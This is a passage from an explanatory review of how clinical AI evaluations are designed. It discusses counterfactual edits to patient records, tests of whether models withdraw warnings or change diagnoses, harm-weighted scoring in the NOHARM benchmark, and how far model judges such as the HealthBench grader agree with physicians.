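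The reversal also depends on how many files each kind of edit happened to fit. Surgery edits make up 306 of the 789 files, so they strongly influence the average. If the four kinds of edit in the table counted equally, GPT-5 would move from fourth place to first, and the correlation between the two scores would change from −0.49 to about +0.26. The results for each kind of edit are therefore more informative than the overall ranking.

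Those results differ greatly. All six models did worst on edits about surgery. Apart from the few changes of stage, they did best when an edit added a record of a failed treatment. GPT-5.4 ranked last on three of the four kinds of edit in the table but second when Turk deleted a biomarker.

Turk did not enter the unedited cases repeatedly to measure how much each model's plans vary by chance. Turk ran the models at their default temperature, and in the earlier study of gynaecological cancers, ChatGPT-5's core recommendation often changed when researchers entered the same case again. Some drugs that an edit should have removed may therefore have disappeared from a plan by chance, which would favour the models whose plans vary most.

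### When a model is right to ignore the edit

None of the surgery scores is above 0.172, though the edits themselves may explain much of this. Such low scores look alarming because the timing of cancer treatment depends on whether surgeons have already removed the tumour, and Turk calls the result a safety blind spot in every model tested.

One edit deletes the record of an operation, such as a mastectomy. The model is then expected to switch from recommending adjuvant treatment, which follows surgery and lowers the risk that the cancer returns, to recommending treatment for a tumour that is still there. But notes from later visits may still describe a "post-op" check. A doctor reading that file would probably conclude that someone forgot to record the operation and would still plan adjuvant treatment, but a model that does the same scores 0.

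The 0.5 score has a related problem for this edit. A model can receive it by stating in its explanation that the operation is no longer documented. But the model reads the edited file in a separate run, so it can't detect that a record was removed unless other notes indicate this.

Another edit adds an operation. In some files, this meant surgery to cure the patient after the cancer had spread, which would make little medical sense. Three medical professionals reviewed 100 sampled cases from the whole test and flagged 37 as medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 that involved surgery. Turk notes that a model scores zero if it rightly refuses to follow such an edit, and proposes half credit for models that identify the problem.

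Turk also reports that the surgery scores stay low when only the coherent cases count, but there are only 20 such cases across six models. The model judge and the reviewers both gave an average score of 0.10 across those 20 cases, but they scored individual models differently. The judge gave GPT-5.4 mini an average of 0.33 and Grok 0.10, whereas the reviewers gave GPT-5.4 mini 0 and Grok 0.40.

The larger sample has the same weakness. The judge's score matched the reviewers' majority in 69 of 100 cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 overall, 0.67 for changed biomarkers, 0.16 for surgery and 0.07 for deleted biomarkers. The surgery value is low partly because nearly all the scores were zero, which makes a high kappa difficult to reach. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, with kappas between 0.40 and 0.72. The averages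 for each kind of edit are therefore more reliable than the score for any single patient.

The ranking stayed the same when Claude Opus 4.7 judged every model, although the scores of the five models that GPT-5.4 had judged fell by 4 to 7 percentage points. The choice of judge therefore probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 came last. This comparison doesn't test whether the expected changes were right, because both judges followed the same rules.

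### Letting the model look up the record

Turk repeated 100 of the surgery cases with agents that started without the file and requested one section at a time, such as procedures or medications. The edit was in the record itself, so the agent would see it when it opened the relevant section. "Fully changed" in the table means the model scored 1.

| Model | Score with whole file | Score as agent | Fully changed, whole file | Fully changed, agent |
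|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.070 | 0.273 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 0.065 | 0.235 | 2% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.115 | 0.235 | 2% | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.170 | 0.230 | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.135 | 0.160 | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 3% | 0% |

Five of the six models scored higher as agents. GPT-5.4's score stayed the same, although it opened much the same sections as the others. Turk therefore suggests that the model found the information but failed to act on it.

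Much of the improvement came from half marks. Grok's score rose by 0.06, but it didn't fully change its recommendations any more often than before. Half marks account for 11 of the 17 percentage points GPT-5 gained.

The agents may also have missed some of the later notes that contradicted the edit, because the system cut off each section at 8 kilobytes. If so, part of the rise would come from seeing fewer contradictions rather than from better use of the facts. Turk plans to test the models on the same extracts without the agent system, which would help separate these explanations.

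### The smallest change that would alter the answer

Another approach is to ask the model which fact would change its answer. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. After a model answered a question, the researchers set the target as the first option it had not selected. The model then had to rewrite the question with the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, and answer it again. An attempt was valid if the new answer was the target and the change was plausible and small.

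In one question, a 50 kg man needs a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. Heparin spreads through a volume of 60 mL per kilogram of body weight, and the target concentration is 0.5 units per mL. MedGemma-27B correctly answered 1,500 units (60 × 50 × 0.5). To make 3,000 units correct, it changed the man's weight to 100 kg, which is valid because doubling the weight doubles the dose.

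Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 385 of the failures, the model's change left its answer the same. For example, GPT-4o mini was asked to change a question about Crohn's disease so that it had a different answer, but it only changed the patient from a man to a woman. Another 175 attempts changed too much, 104 restated the target without changing the clinical facts, and eight had an unreadable format.

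| Model | Accuracy | Valid changes |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

DeepSeek was far more accurate than OpenBioLLM but made fewer valid changes. Answering a question and writing a good variation of it are separate abilities, but the second also depends on whether a small change to the question can make the target answer correct. The order of the options determined whether a model got an easy target or an unrealistic one. In the heparin question, another option was 30 units, which would be correct with the same formula and concentration only if the man weighed 1 kg.

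A change counted as valid may also be medically wrong. The study checked whether the model chose the target answer and whether a model judge rated the change plausible, but not whether the target was the correct answer to the rewritten question. A model that is easily led towards a suggested answer could therefore pass. GPT-4o mini made 837 of the 900 plausibility judgments, including some about its own output, and no clinician took part.

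Purkayastha and colleagues also ran an invariance test on the same questions, adding a patient's race and sex at the start. The answer changed in 20.3% of comparisons. But the added phrase usually described a 45-year-old, even when the original patient was a different age. Some versions were therefore contradictory too, beginning with a 45-year-old man and continuing with a 25-year-old woman, so not every change was a reaction to race or sex.

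### Warnings that models fail to withdraw

Tests with clearer rules give stronger evidence that models often keep an answer after the reason for it no longer applies. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 467 questions built from published prescribing rules, all checked by experts. For example, if a rule advises against a drug for people over 65 and the patient's age changes from 80 to 45, the model should withdraw its warning.

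The test includes 89 matched pairs of questions in which a change in the patient's facts determines whether the rule applies. A model must answer both questions correctly to get credit for a pair, so always giving a warning earns no credit. On average, the 28 models got only 20.0% of pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 48.3%, and GPT-5 scored 38.2%.

Models were less accurate at withdrawing a warning than at raising one. Across the published results for all 28 models, accuracy averaged about 58% when the rule applied and 37% when it didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 62.0% and 35.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, with 74.6% and 77.9%. Hou and colleagues also found that the changed fact often appeared in a model's explanation even though the model kept the old warning.

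The answer format may account for part of the gap. When a warning no longer applies, the correct option is often "None of the above", and the earlier experiments with that option suggest that models tend to avoid it even when no patient is involved. An open-ended question about whether the drug is safe for the patient would avoid this problem.

Models show a similar tendency to keep their first answer on diagnosis tests. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases in which replacing the key evidence changes the correct diagnosis. Physicians examined 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly, but got both cases in a pair right only 15.8% of the time. When it got the original right, it gave the edited case the same diagnosis 51.9% of the time. The figures for correct answers imply that it found the new diagnosis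 in about 29% of these pairs, so it must have given a third diagnosis in the remaining 19%.

Accuracy on the original cases is low partly because Chen and colleagues selected cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally likely. They then replaced evidence for one disease with evidence for the other, which should make the edited case clearer than the original. Keeping the first diagnosis is therefore harder to justify than it would be if both versions were ambiguous.

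### Direction, size and accuracy

Some models respond in the right direction when the change is explicit. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave Qwen3-8B intensive-care records and its own earlier estimate of the patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. They then gave it new breathing measurements that were slightly, moderately or much worse or better than before.

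| Size of the change | Average change in risk, worse measurements | Average change in risk, better measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Small | +16 points | −12 points |
| Moderate | +31 points | −19 points |
| Large | +45 points | −26 points |

The risk estimate rose in at least 97% of cases when the measurements got worse and fell in 87% to 92% when they improved. Repeating the old measurements changed it by only 0.7 points on average, and stating that there were no new measurements did not change it. These controls rule out the possibility that the estimate shifts whenever text is added.

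The response to improvement is weaker partly because an estimate of 30%, for example, can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the difference remained for moderate and large changes but reversed slightly for small ones. A directional test can establish which way a risk estimate should move but usually not how far, and a doctor might reasonably react faster to bad news.

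The same model's risk estimate also rose by 26 points on average when the researchers raised an invented earlier estimate from 10% to 90% and kept the current measurements the same. Passing the directional test shows that a model treats a low oxygen level as a bad sign, but not that it can predict who will need a ventilator. Given one record from shortly before a patient needed a ventilator and one with no such need in the next 24 hours, Qwen3-8B would assign the higher risk to the right one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

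Models also respond less reliably when the changed fact is inside a long note. In the *DeVisE* study, predicted mortality risk moved in the expected direction after 88% of vital-sign changes in the short summaries, but after 67% in the full notes. The predicted outcome flipped in 21.9% of cases with the summaries and 4.4% with the full notes. A smaller response is reasonable when a note contains much more information about the patient, but the extra information doesn't explain why the direction was right less often. Some edits were implausible. The lowest range for heart rate ran from 1 to 40 beats a minute, and a model could sensibly treat a heart rate of 5 in an otherwise stable patient as a typing error.

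Some recommendations should also change with the patient's wishes. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life to two cases and predicted whether treatment should become more or less aggressive. Four models moved in the expected direction in 62.5% to 100% of the tests. They acknowledged the preference every time, but their ratings of how aggressive their own recommendations were changed by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. This was a small pilot that ran each test once, but it suggests that models may mention a patient's wishes without giving them much weight.

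### Using both tests together

A directional test needs an invariance test beside it because an unstable model will sometimes change its answer in the expected direction by chance. Suppose two models each change a yes-or-no decision in 35% of the cases where a changed fact should change it. After a harmless rewording, the first model also changes its decision in 30% of cases, and the second in 5%. The first model responds to the fact only 5 percentage points more often than to the rewording, compared with 30 points for the second, so only the second gives much sign of using the fact.

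Both tests should use the same patients, because a model may be stable on easy cases and unresponsive on hard ones. Physicians' answers could help decide which test each edited case belongs to. *Sense and Sensitivity* kept the cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, to check whether the models' answers did too. The cases in which the majority changed could form a directional test, with the physicians' new answer as the expected one. This test would need more physicians per case, or repeated readings of the same message, to make sure that the edit caused the change.

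| After a harmless rewording | After a relevant fact changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice stays the same | Advice changes as expected | The model uses the fact and ignores the wording, though its advice may still be wrong |
| Advice stays the same | Advice stays the same | The model ignores the fact, or has good reason to distrust the edit |
| Advice changes | Advice changes as expected | The model may use the fact, but some of the expected changes may be chance |
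| Advice changes | Advice stays the same or changes the wrong way | The model responds to wording more than to the patient's condition |

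## Which errors could harm a patient, and how are they weighed?

A flip rate counts every changed decision equally, just as accuracy counts every error equally. But an unnecessary trip to hospital may take up a healthy person's afternoon, while advice to stay at home can kill someone who is having a heart attack. An evaluator judging a model's safety must also find out which kinds of error it makes and decide how bad each one is.

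### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Suppose two triage models read messages from the same 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have an emergency. Each model makes 100 errors, so both are 90% accurate. The cautious model mostly sends healthy people to hospital, and the lenient one mostly misses emergencies. To compare them, an evaluator gives each kind of error a weight and adds up the total:

$$\text{harm} = w_u\, n_u + w_m\, n_m$$

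Here *n* is the number of errors and *w* the weight, with *u* for unnecessary trips and *m* for missed emergencies.

| Model | Unnecessary trips | Missed emergencies | Total if a missed emergency counts 24 and a trip 1 | Total if only trips count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90 | 10 | 330 | 90 |
| Lenient | 10 | 90 | 2,170 | 10 |

With weights of 24 and 1, the lenient model does more than six times as much harm, but a manager who cared only about crowding in the emergency department would prefer it.

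Those second weights have to be extreme because the two models make the same number of errors. In that case, the cautious one scores better whenever a missed emergency counts for more than an unnecessary trip, and few people would dispute that it should. The exact weights matter more when the totals differ. Suppose developers make the cautious model even more cautious, so that it misses only five emergencies but sends 290 healthy people to hospital. Its accuracy falls to 70.5%, and it causes 40 more unnecessary trips for each extra emergency it catches. The change makes the model worse if a missed emergency counts 24 times as much as an unnecessary trip (its weighted error total rises from 330 to 410), but better if it counts 100 times as much (the total falls from 1,090 to 790).

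### How NOHARM grades actions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that weighs errors in this way. The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a specialist uses the patient's record to answer a primary care doctor's written question. The 2026 version has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Physicians altered details to protect the patients' identities, and every specialist who reviewed a case had to approve both the case and the recommended care.

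The benchmark also includes ten variants of each case. A language model proposed 20 changes, such as adding a past illness, and specialists picked ten that would make the case look different without changing their advice. The 1,000 variants therefore test whether a model's advice also stays the same.

The team listed actions a model might recommend by asking eight language models for both good and bad suggestions. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings. The scale combines an established method for judging whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms with the World Health Organization's definitions of severity.

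| Rating | Should the model recommend it? | Possible error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Omission | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Yes | Omission | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Yes | Omission | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | No | Commission | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | No | Commission | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | No | Commission | Severe | 24 |

For a simple urinary infection, for example, leaving out a standard antibiotic is an error of omission, and prescribing opioids for the pain is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops one tier.

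The main score is an F1 that uses these weights. Precision is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. Both count only actions on the experts' list.

In an invented case, a patient has a newly swollen, painful leg. The list has three appropriate actions: a scan for a blood clot (severe if omitted), a review of the patient's medicines (moderate) and advice to raise the leg (mild). It also has one inappropriate action, an unneeded X-ray (mild). Two models each recommend the X-ray and two of the three appropriate actions, so both have an ordinary F1 of 0.67.

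| | Model that omits the scan | Model that omits the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted precision | 9/10 = 0.90 | 32/33 = 0.97 |
| Weighted recall | 9/33 = 0.27 | 32/33 = 0.97 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Final score | 0 | 0.97 |

The first model's final score is zero because NOHARM gives no credit for a case in which the model makes a severe error. NOHARM also penalizes very long answers, since a model could otherwise raise its recall by listing as much as possible.

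### Severe errors and omissions

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

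Doing nothing can only cause errors of omission, so about 37 of the 100 cases must have had an action that all three physicians considered critical. Across all systems, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. If that share also holds for the worst model, the model left out a critical action in about 20 of those 37 cases. The true number may be higher, because omissions made up a larger share of weaker models' severe errors.

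The 37% reflects how much was at stake in these cases, but doing nothing was not a realistic alternative because the patients' doctors had already asked a specialist for advice.

The scoring method may overstate the share of errors that are omissions. Omitting a needed action on the list always counts as an error, but a harmful recommendation counts only if it matches something on the list. The list includes bad suggestions from eight models, so it probably covers the common mistakes, but a newer model could make a dangerous suggestion that isn't on it. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring can count an action as omitted when an answer implies it without stating it.

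Prompting the general-purpose models to be complete improved their scores, which suggests that some omissions came from keeping answers short rather than from lacking information. The same prompting made the clinical tools worse. Having a second model revise the first one's answer also reduced potential harm, although some combinations of models did worse than a single model.

Across all the models, those with higher scores on six other benchmarks tended to make fewer severe errors. Among the top half of models on each benchmark, this relationship almost disappeared. Correlations usually weaken when scores cover a narrower range, so this doesn't prove that general ability stops mattering. But a hospital would normally be choosing among the top models, and the other benchmarks were little help in predicting which of those made fewer severe errors.

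### Variants that should not change the advice

Wu and colleagues report that every model did worse on the variants, but the clinical tools' scores fell less than those of general-purpose models. The article's text does not give the average decline. Its graph for the leading models compares each model's average score with its lowest score on any variant of a case, and the lowest score must be below the average unless all the scores are equal.

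As in other worst-case tests, chance errors alone can make this gap large, especially because a single severe error reduces a variant's score to zero. Measuring the effect of the variants would require running the original case ten times too and comparing its lowest score with theirs.

In the study, the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between cases, was between about 0.5 and 0.85. The remaining variation, roughly 15% to 50%, comes from differences between versions of the same case, which include both the effects of the changes and ordinary run-to-run variation.

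Because versions of a case tend to get similar scores, the 1,100 tasks also contain less information than 1,100 unrelated cases would. With *m* versions of each case and an intraclass correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of unrelated cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{1100}{1 + 10\rho}$$

This is between about 116 and 183, so a severe-error rate of 2.9% is uncertain by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points either way. That uncertainty helps explain why the study couldn't distinguish between the best tools.

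### Too little care and too much

NOHARM's physicians rated only medical harm to the patient and ignored costs and pressure on the health system. Many wasteful actions therefore ended up in the "uncertain" group, where they have little weight. *Sense and Sensitivity*, the MIT group's comparison of models with physicians, measures unnecessary care separately. It plots a harm rate, which reflects necessary care that a reader failed to recommend, against an overburden rate, which reflects unnecessary care that a reader recommended.

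The study shows these rates only in a graph, but its tables allow an estimate. If a share *π* of patients need a visit, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}$$

The study also reports balanced accuracy, and the two figures together determine sensitivity and specificity. The more common answer was correct in about 85% of cases, so the table assumes that 85% of patients needed a visit. It gives estimates of both measures for the original messages.

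| Reader | Accuracy on VISIT | Needed a visit but not told to come | Didn't need a visit but told to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 3% | 6% |
| Physicians | 94.0% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5% | 2% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 82.8% | 16% | 22% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.1% | 29% | 35% |

Averaged over all three questions, Llama and Qwen were almost equally accurate, at 89.7% and 89.9%. But Llama recommended visits for most of the patients who didn't need one, while missing fewer than Qwen of those who did. On whether patients could look after themselves at home, Llama had the highest accuracy of all, at 90.7% against 85.4% for physicians. This was partly because it rarely recommended self-care, and in this set of cases self-care was usually the wrong choice.

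Whether Llama or Qwen is safer depends on the patients as well as on how the errors are weighted. Among 100 patients like those in the study, Llama would miss about four fewer necessary visits than Qwen and recommend about seven more unnecessary ones. Many clinics would accept that ratio of fewer than two extra unnecessary visits for each necessary one gained. If only 15 of the 100 patients needed a visit and the error rates stayed the same, Llama would recommend about 50 to 60 extra unnecessary visits for each necessary one gained. A model that looks suitably careful on a test set of sick patients could therefore overwhelm a clinic whose patients mostly have minor complaints.

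Changing how a patient is described can shift both rates. By the same calculation, swapping the patient's gender raised GPT-4o's rate of unnecessary visits from about 6% to 28%, and its rate of missed visits from 3% to 7%. The physicians' rate of unnecessary visits rose from about 10% to 20%, and their rate of missed visits from 5% to 6%, though part of their increase may come from how the study set the correct answers. Only about 100 of the patients didn't need a visit, so the rates of unnecessary visits are less certain than the rates of missed visits.

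The study concludes that models generally recommend more unnecessary care than physicians. The estimates support this for four of the five models on VISIT, but not for GPT-4o on the original messages. With gender swapped, DeepSeek missed about 38% of the necessary visits and recommended about 54% of the unnecessary ones, so making it more or less cautious wouldn't fix both errors.

### When the prompt changes the direction of errors

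The instructions a model receives can also affect which errors it makes. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026), in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, tested four models on a dental treatment that keeps the living tissue inside a damaged tooth. They turned a guideline into 26 yes-or-no questions and asked each one repeatedly over three days, with and without the instruction "You are an experienced endodontist." (An endodontist specialises in the inside of teeth.)

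A wrong "yes" could lead a dentist to try to save tissue that is already dead. A wrong "no" could lead to an unnecessary root canal. Average accuracy was between 91% and 97%, but the models' errors went in different directions:

- GPT-5 wrongly answered "yes" 15.1% of the time without the instruction and 15.9% with it.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "yes" only 1.6% of the time in both conditions, but its wrong "no" answers rose from 3.7% to 10.2% with the instruction.
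- DeepSeek-V3's wrong "yes" answers fell from 10.3% to 6.3% with the instruction, and it then gave no wrong "no" answers at all.

None of these changes within a model was statistically significant. The percentages imply that "yes" was correct for only 12 questions, each of which the analysis counts nine times. Gemini's wrong "no" answers therefore rose from 4 to 11 out of 108. All seven extra errors could come from a single question that it had answered correctly.

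The consequences of a wrong answer also depend on how the question is phrased. If a question asks whether a dentist should avoid the treatment, a wrong "no" encourages the treatment instead of discouraging it. The guideline questions also cover matters such as materials and follow-up, where a wrong answer may not lead to more or less treatment. Güngör Us and colleagues acknowledge that their error rates describe decisions, not patient outcomes.

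Zhang and Beheshti's cautious prompt made MedGemma 27B flag far fewer notes, which is stronger evidence that a prompt can change the balance of errors. A hospital that edits its prompt should therefore recheck missed problems and false alarms separately.

### Who sets the weights, and how far experts agree

In NOHARM, physicians rated how severe each error was, but the researchers chose how much each level of severity should count. They tried many sets of weights to find a range where small changes barely affected the ranking of the models, then took the lowest weights that gave a rank correlation of 0.95 with neighbouring sets. Under these weights, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad.

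The exact weights seem to matter little for ranking these systems. Ranking them only by how rarely they made severe errors gave almost the same order as the main score (a Spearman correlation of 0.96, ignoring the sign), probably because the better systems made fewer errors of most kinds. The weights matter more when one model misses fewer emergencies by recommending more unnecessary care, as in the comparison of Llama and Qwen.

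The physicians' ratings agreed in 95.5% of cases for actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. But Wu and colleagues counted three ratings as agreeing if they fell within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though they correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm, weighted 1, 8 and 24. The 95.5% shows that the physicians usually agreed on whether to do something, but not on how dangerous it would be to leave it out.

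In 84% of cases the agreement was closer, with at least two identical ratings and the third within one point. Even then, two ratings of 9 and one of 8 would make an omission moderate instead of severe. If each physician independently had an 80% chance of rating an omission as severe, all three would do so only 51% of the time (0.8³). The rule prevents one unusually worried physician from having an error classified as severe, but it also excludes from the published rates errors that two of the three physicians considered severe.

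The raters were all physicians, and Wu and colleagues note that the ratings reflect practice at academic medical centres. Patients may weigh the same errors differently. Someone who lives three hours from a hospital may object more to an unnecessary referral, while someone whose cancer was once missed may accept many unnecessary tests to avoid another miss. Publishing the number of errors of each kind and severity could let a hospital or patient group apply its own weights.

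### Potential harm and observed harm

No patient received care based on the answers in these tests. A severe error in NOHARM is advice that could cause severe harm if someone followed it directly. Whether a patient would actually be harmed depends on what the doctor already planned, whether anyone noticed the error in time, and how the illness developed.

Suppose a model leaves out a critical test in 10% of cases. If the doctor orders the test anyway in 70% of those cases, and the delay does lasting damage to one in ten of the remaining patients, then 0.3% of all patients suffer lasting damage (0.10 × 0.30 × 0.10). NOHARM estimates only the first of these three numbers. In the same paper's randomised study, physicians wrote plans with and without a model's help. The study used the same scoring, so it also measured potential harm.

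The rates also depend on which cases the researchers chose. They looked for clinically significant consultations with enough detail, so severe errors may be more common in NOHARM than in a doctor's everyday questions. But the cases are mostly puzzling outpatient problems of low urgency, so the results may not carry over to hospital wards, where a missed action can do damage within hours. Wu and colleagues therefore advise against reading the rates as the frequency of harm in real care.

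Most comparisons of models with doctors have the same limit. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists recent trials and expert reviews in which leading models matched or outperformed clinicians on some diagnostic and treatment tasks. Most of these studies used simulated or structured cases, so they can't establish that the models are safe or effective for real patients.

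## Can language models do the checking in place of clinicians?

Clinicians can't grade thousands of answers after every update to a model, so many researchers use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews this work and describes rapid growth over the two years it covers. GREEN's error counts and Turk's scores for the edited cancer files come from such judges.

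### How a model judge works

The judge's prompt usually contains the source material, the output to grade and a rubric (a written list of criteria). It may also contain a reference answer. The judge returns a score or a verdict for each criterion, often with a reason. For the woman who feels tired during cancer treatment, one criterion might be "tells her to come in this week for a blood count". The judge should find that the first reply meets this criterion and the second does not.

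To validate a judge, researchers have clinicians grade the same outputs and measure how well the two agree. The plain percentage can mislead. If 95% of answers are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater approves. For the judge that approves everything, both are 95%, so kappa is zero. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test on cancer of the upper throat, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on 77.6% of 1,013 criteria, and kappa was 0.547. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 50.5%, so the judge achieved 55% of the possible improvement over chance.

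For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between items}}{\text{variance between items} + \text{variance between raters of the same item}}$$

If the variance between summaries is 4 and the variance between raters is 1, the ICC is 0.8. If the summaries are all of similar quality and their variance is only 1, the ICC falls to 0.5, even though the raters disagree no more than before.

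### Judges of summaries and clinical reasoning

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges using the PDSQI-9, a version of the PDQI-9 form adapted to summaries written by models. The form covers nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The judges received the same patient notes, summary and rubric as seven human raters.

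The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini with five graded examples in its prompt. On 40 test summaries, its median score over seven runs had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the median score from the seven people. The model took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary, whereas a person took about ten minutes.

The human raters' ICC with one another was 0.867, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because taking medians removes much of the disagreement between individuals. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.677 for the same judge. On a second task, summarising a patient's active problems, the ICC was 0.710.

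An overall ICC also doesn't show whether the judge would notice a missing allergy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges where even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately.

Models used as judges can also disagree widely with one another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the answers to one set of diagnostic cases an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave the same answers 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave them 57%. A researcher who switched judges between two tests could mistake that gap for a large change in the model being tested. The paper compared eight models with physicians on five clinical reasoning tasks, and no model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five.

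Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose on every task and, on three of the five, matched physicians' agreement with one another. Adapting a judge this way takes few scored cases, but the judge also learns the panel's scoring habits, so it will be lenient if the panel is.

Using several language models as judges doesn't remove the need for clinicians, because the models may share a bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on the same 50 answers.

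### HealthBench and its grader

OpenAI's HealthBench, which supplied cases for Pan and colleagues' stress test, is the best-known test that relies on a language model as the judge. It has 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each of the physicians' criteria for that conversation. The reply's score is the share of the available points it earns.

OpenAI validated the HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the 60,896 verdicts. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709. Physicians marked the criteria as met 77% of the time, so a program that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.672 when physicians are compared with one another.

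The grader therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician would. This is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two raters, who would disagree about that often if each independently gave the typical physician's verdict 87% of the time. A grader that always gave the typical verdict would then agree with any one physician 87% of the time, compared with 77.5% for two physicians. A grader that only matches the 77.5% is about as reliable as one physician and less reliable than a panel.

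Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect.

A newer grader did better on a Japanese version of HealthBench. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians had a kappa of 0.51 with each other, and the best grader had a kappa of 0.70 with the final labels, set after the physicians' disagreements were resolved. But graders that agree with physicians about equally well can still give different scores, so HealthBench scores are comparable only when the grader is the same. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B as its grader, whose macro-F1 against HealthBench's physicians was 0.698, close to GPT-4.1's. Gemma gave the same model a score 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 gave it on the full test, and 11.6 points higher on the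 hard subset.

Even a perfect grader can't penalise an error that no criterion covers. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) took answers from OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one medical error into each, such as a wrong dose. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

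The original and the altered answer most often got the same score. With ties counted as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the HealthBench comparisons, where 50% is chance. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics missed most, although the reviewers agreed that these errors could change care. A physician writing a rubric can require the right drug but can't list every wrong dose a model might add.

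Farrow and colleagues also tried splitting answers into separate claims and checking each against search results. This method found about 78% of the inserted errors in a sample where the rubric scores had tied. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

### Why judges miss omissions

AI scribes draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The lead author works at Composo, a company that runs model judges.

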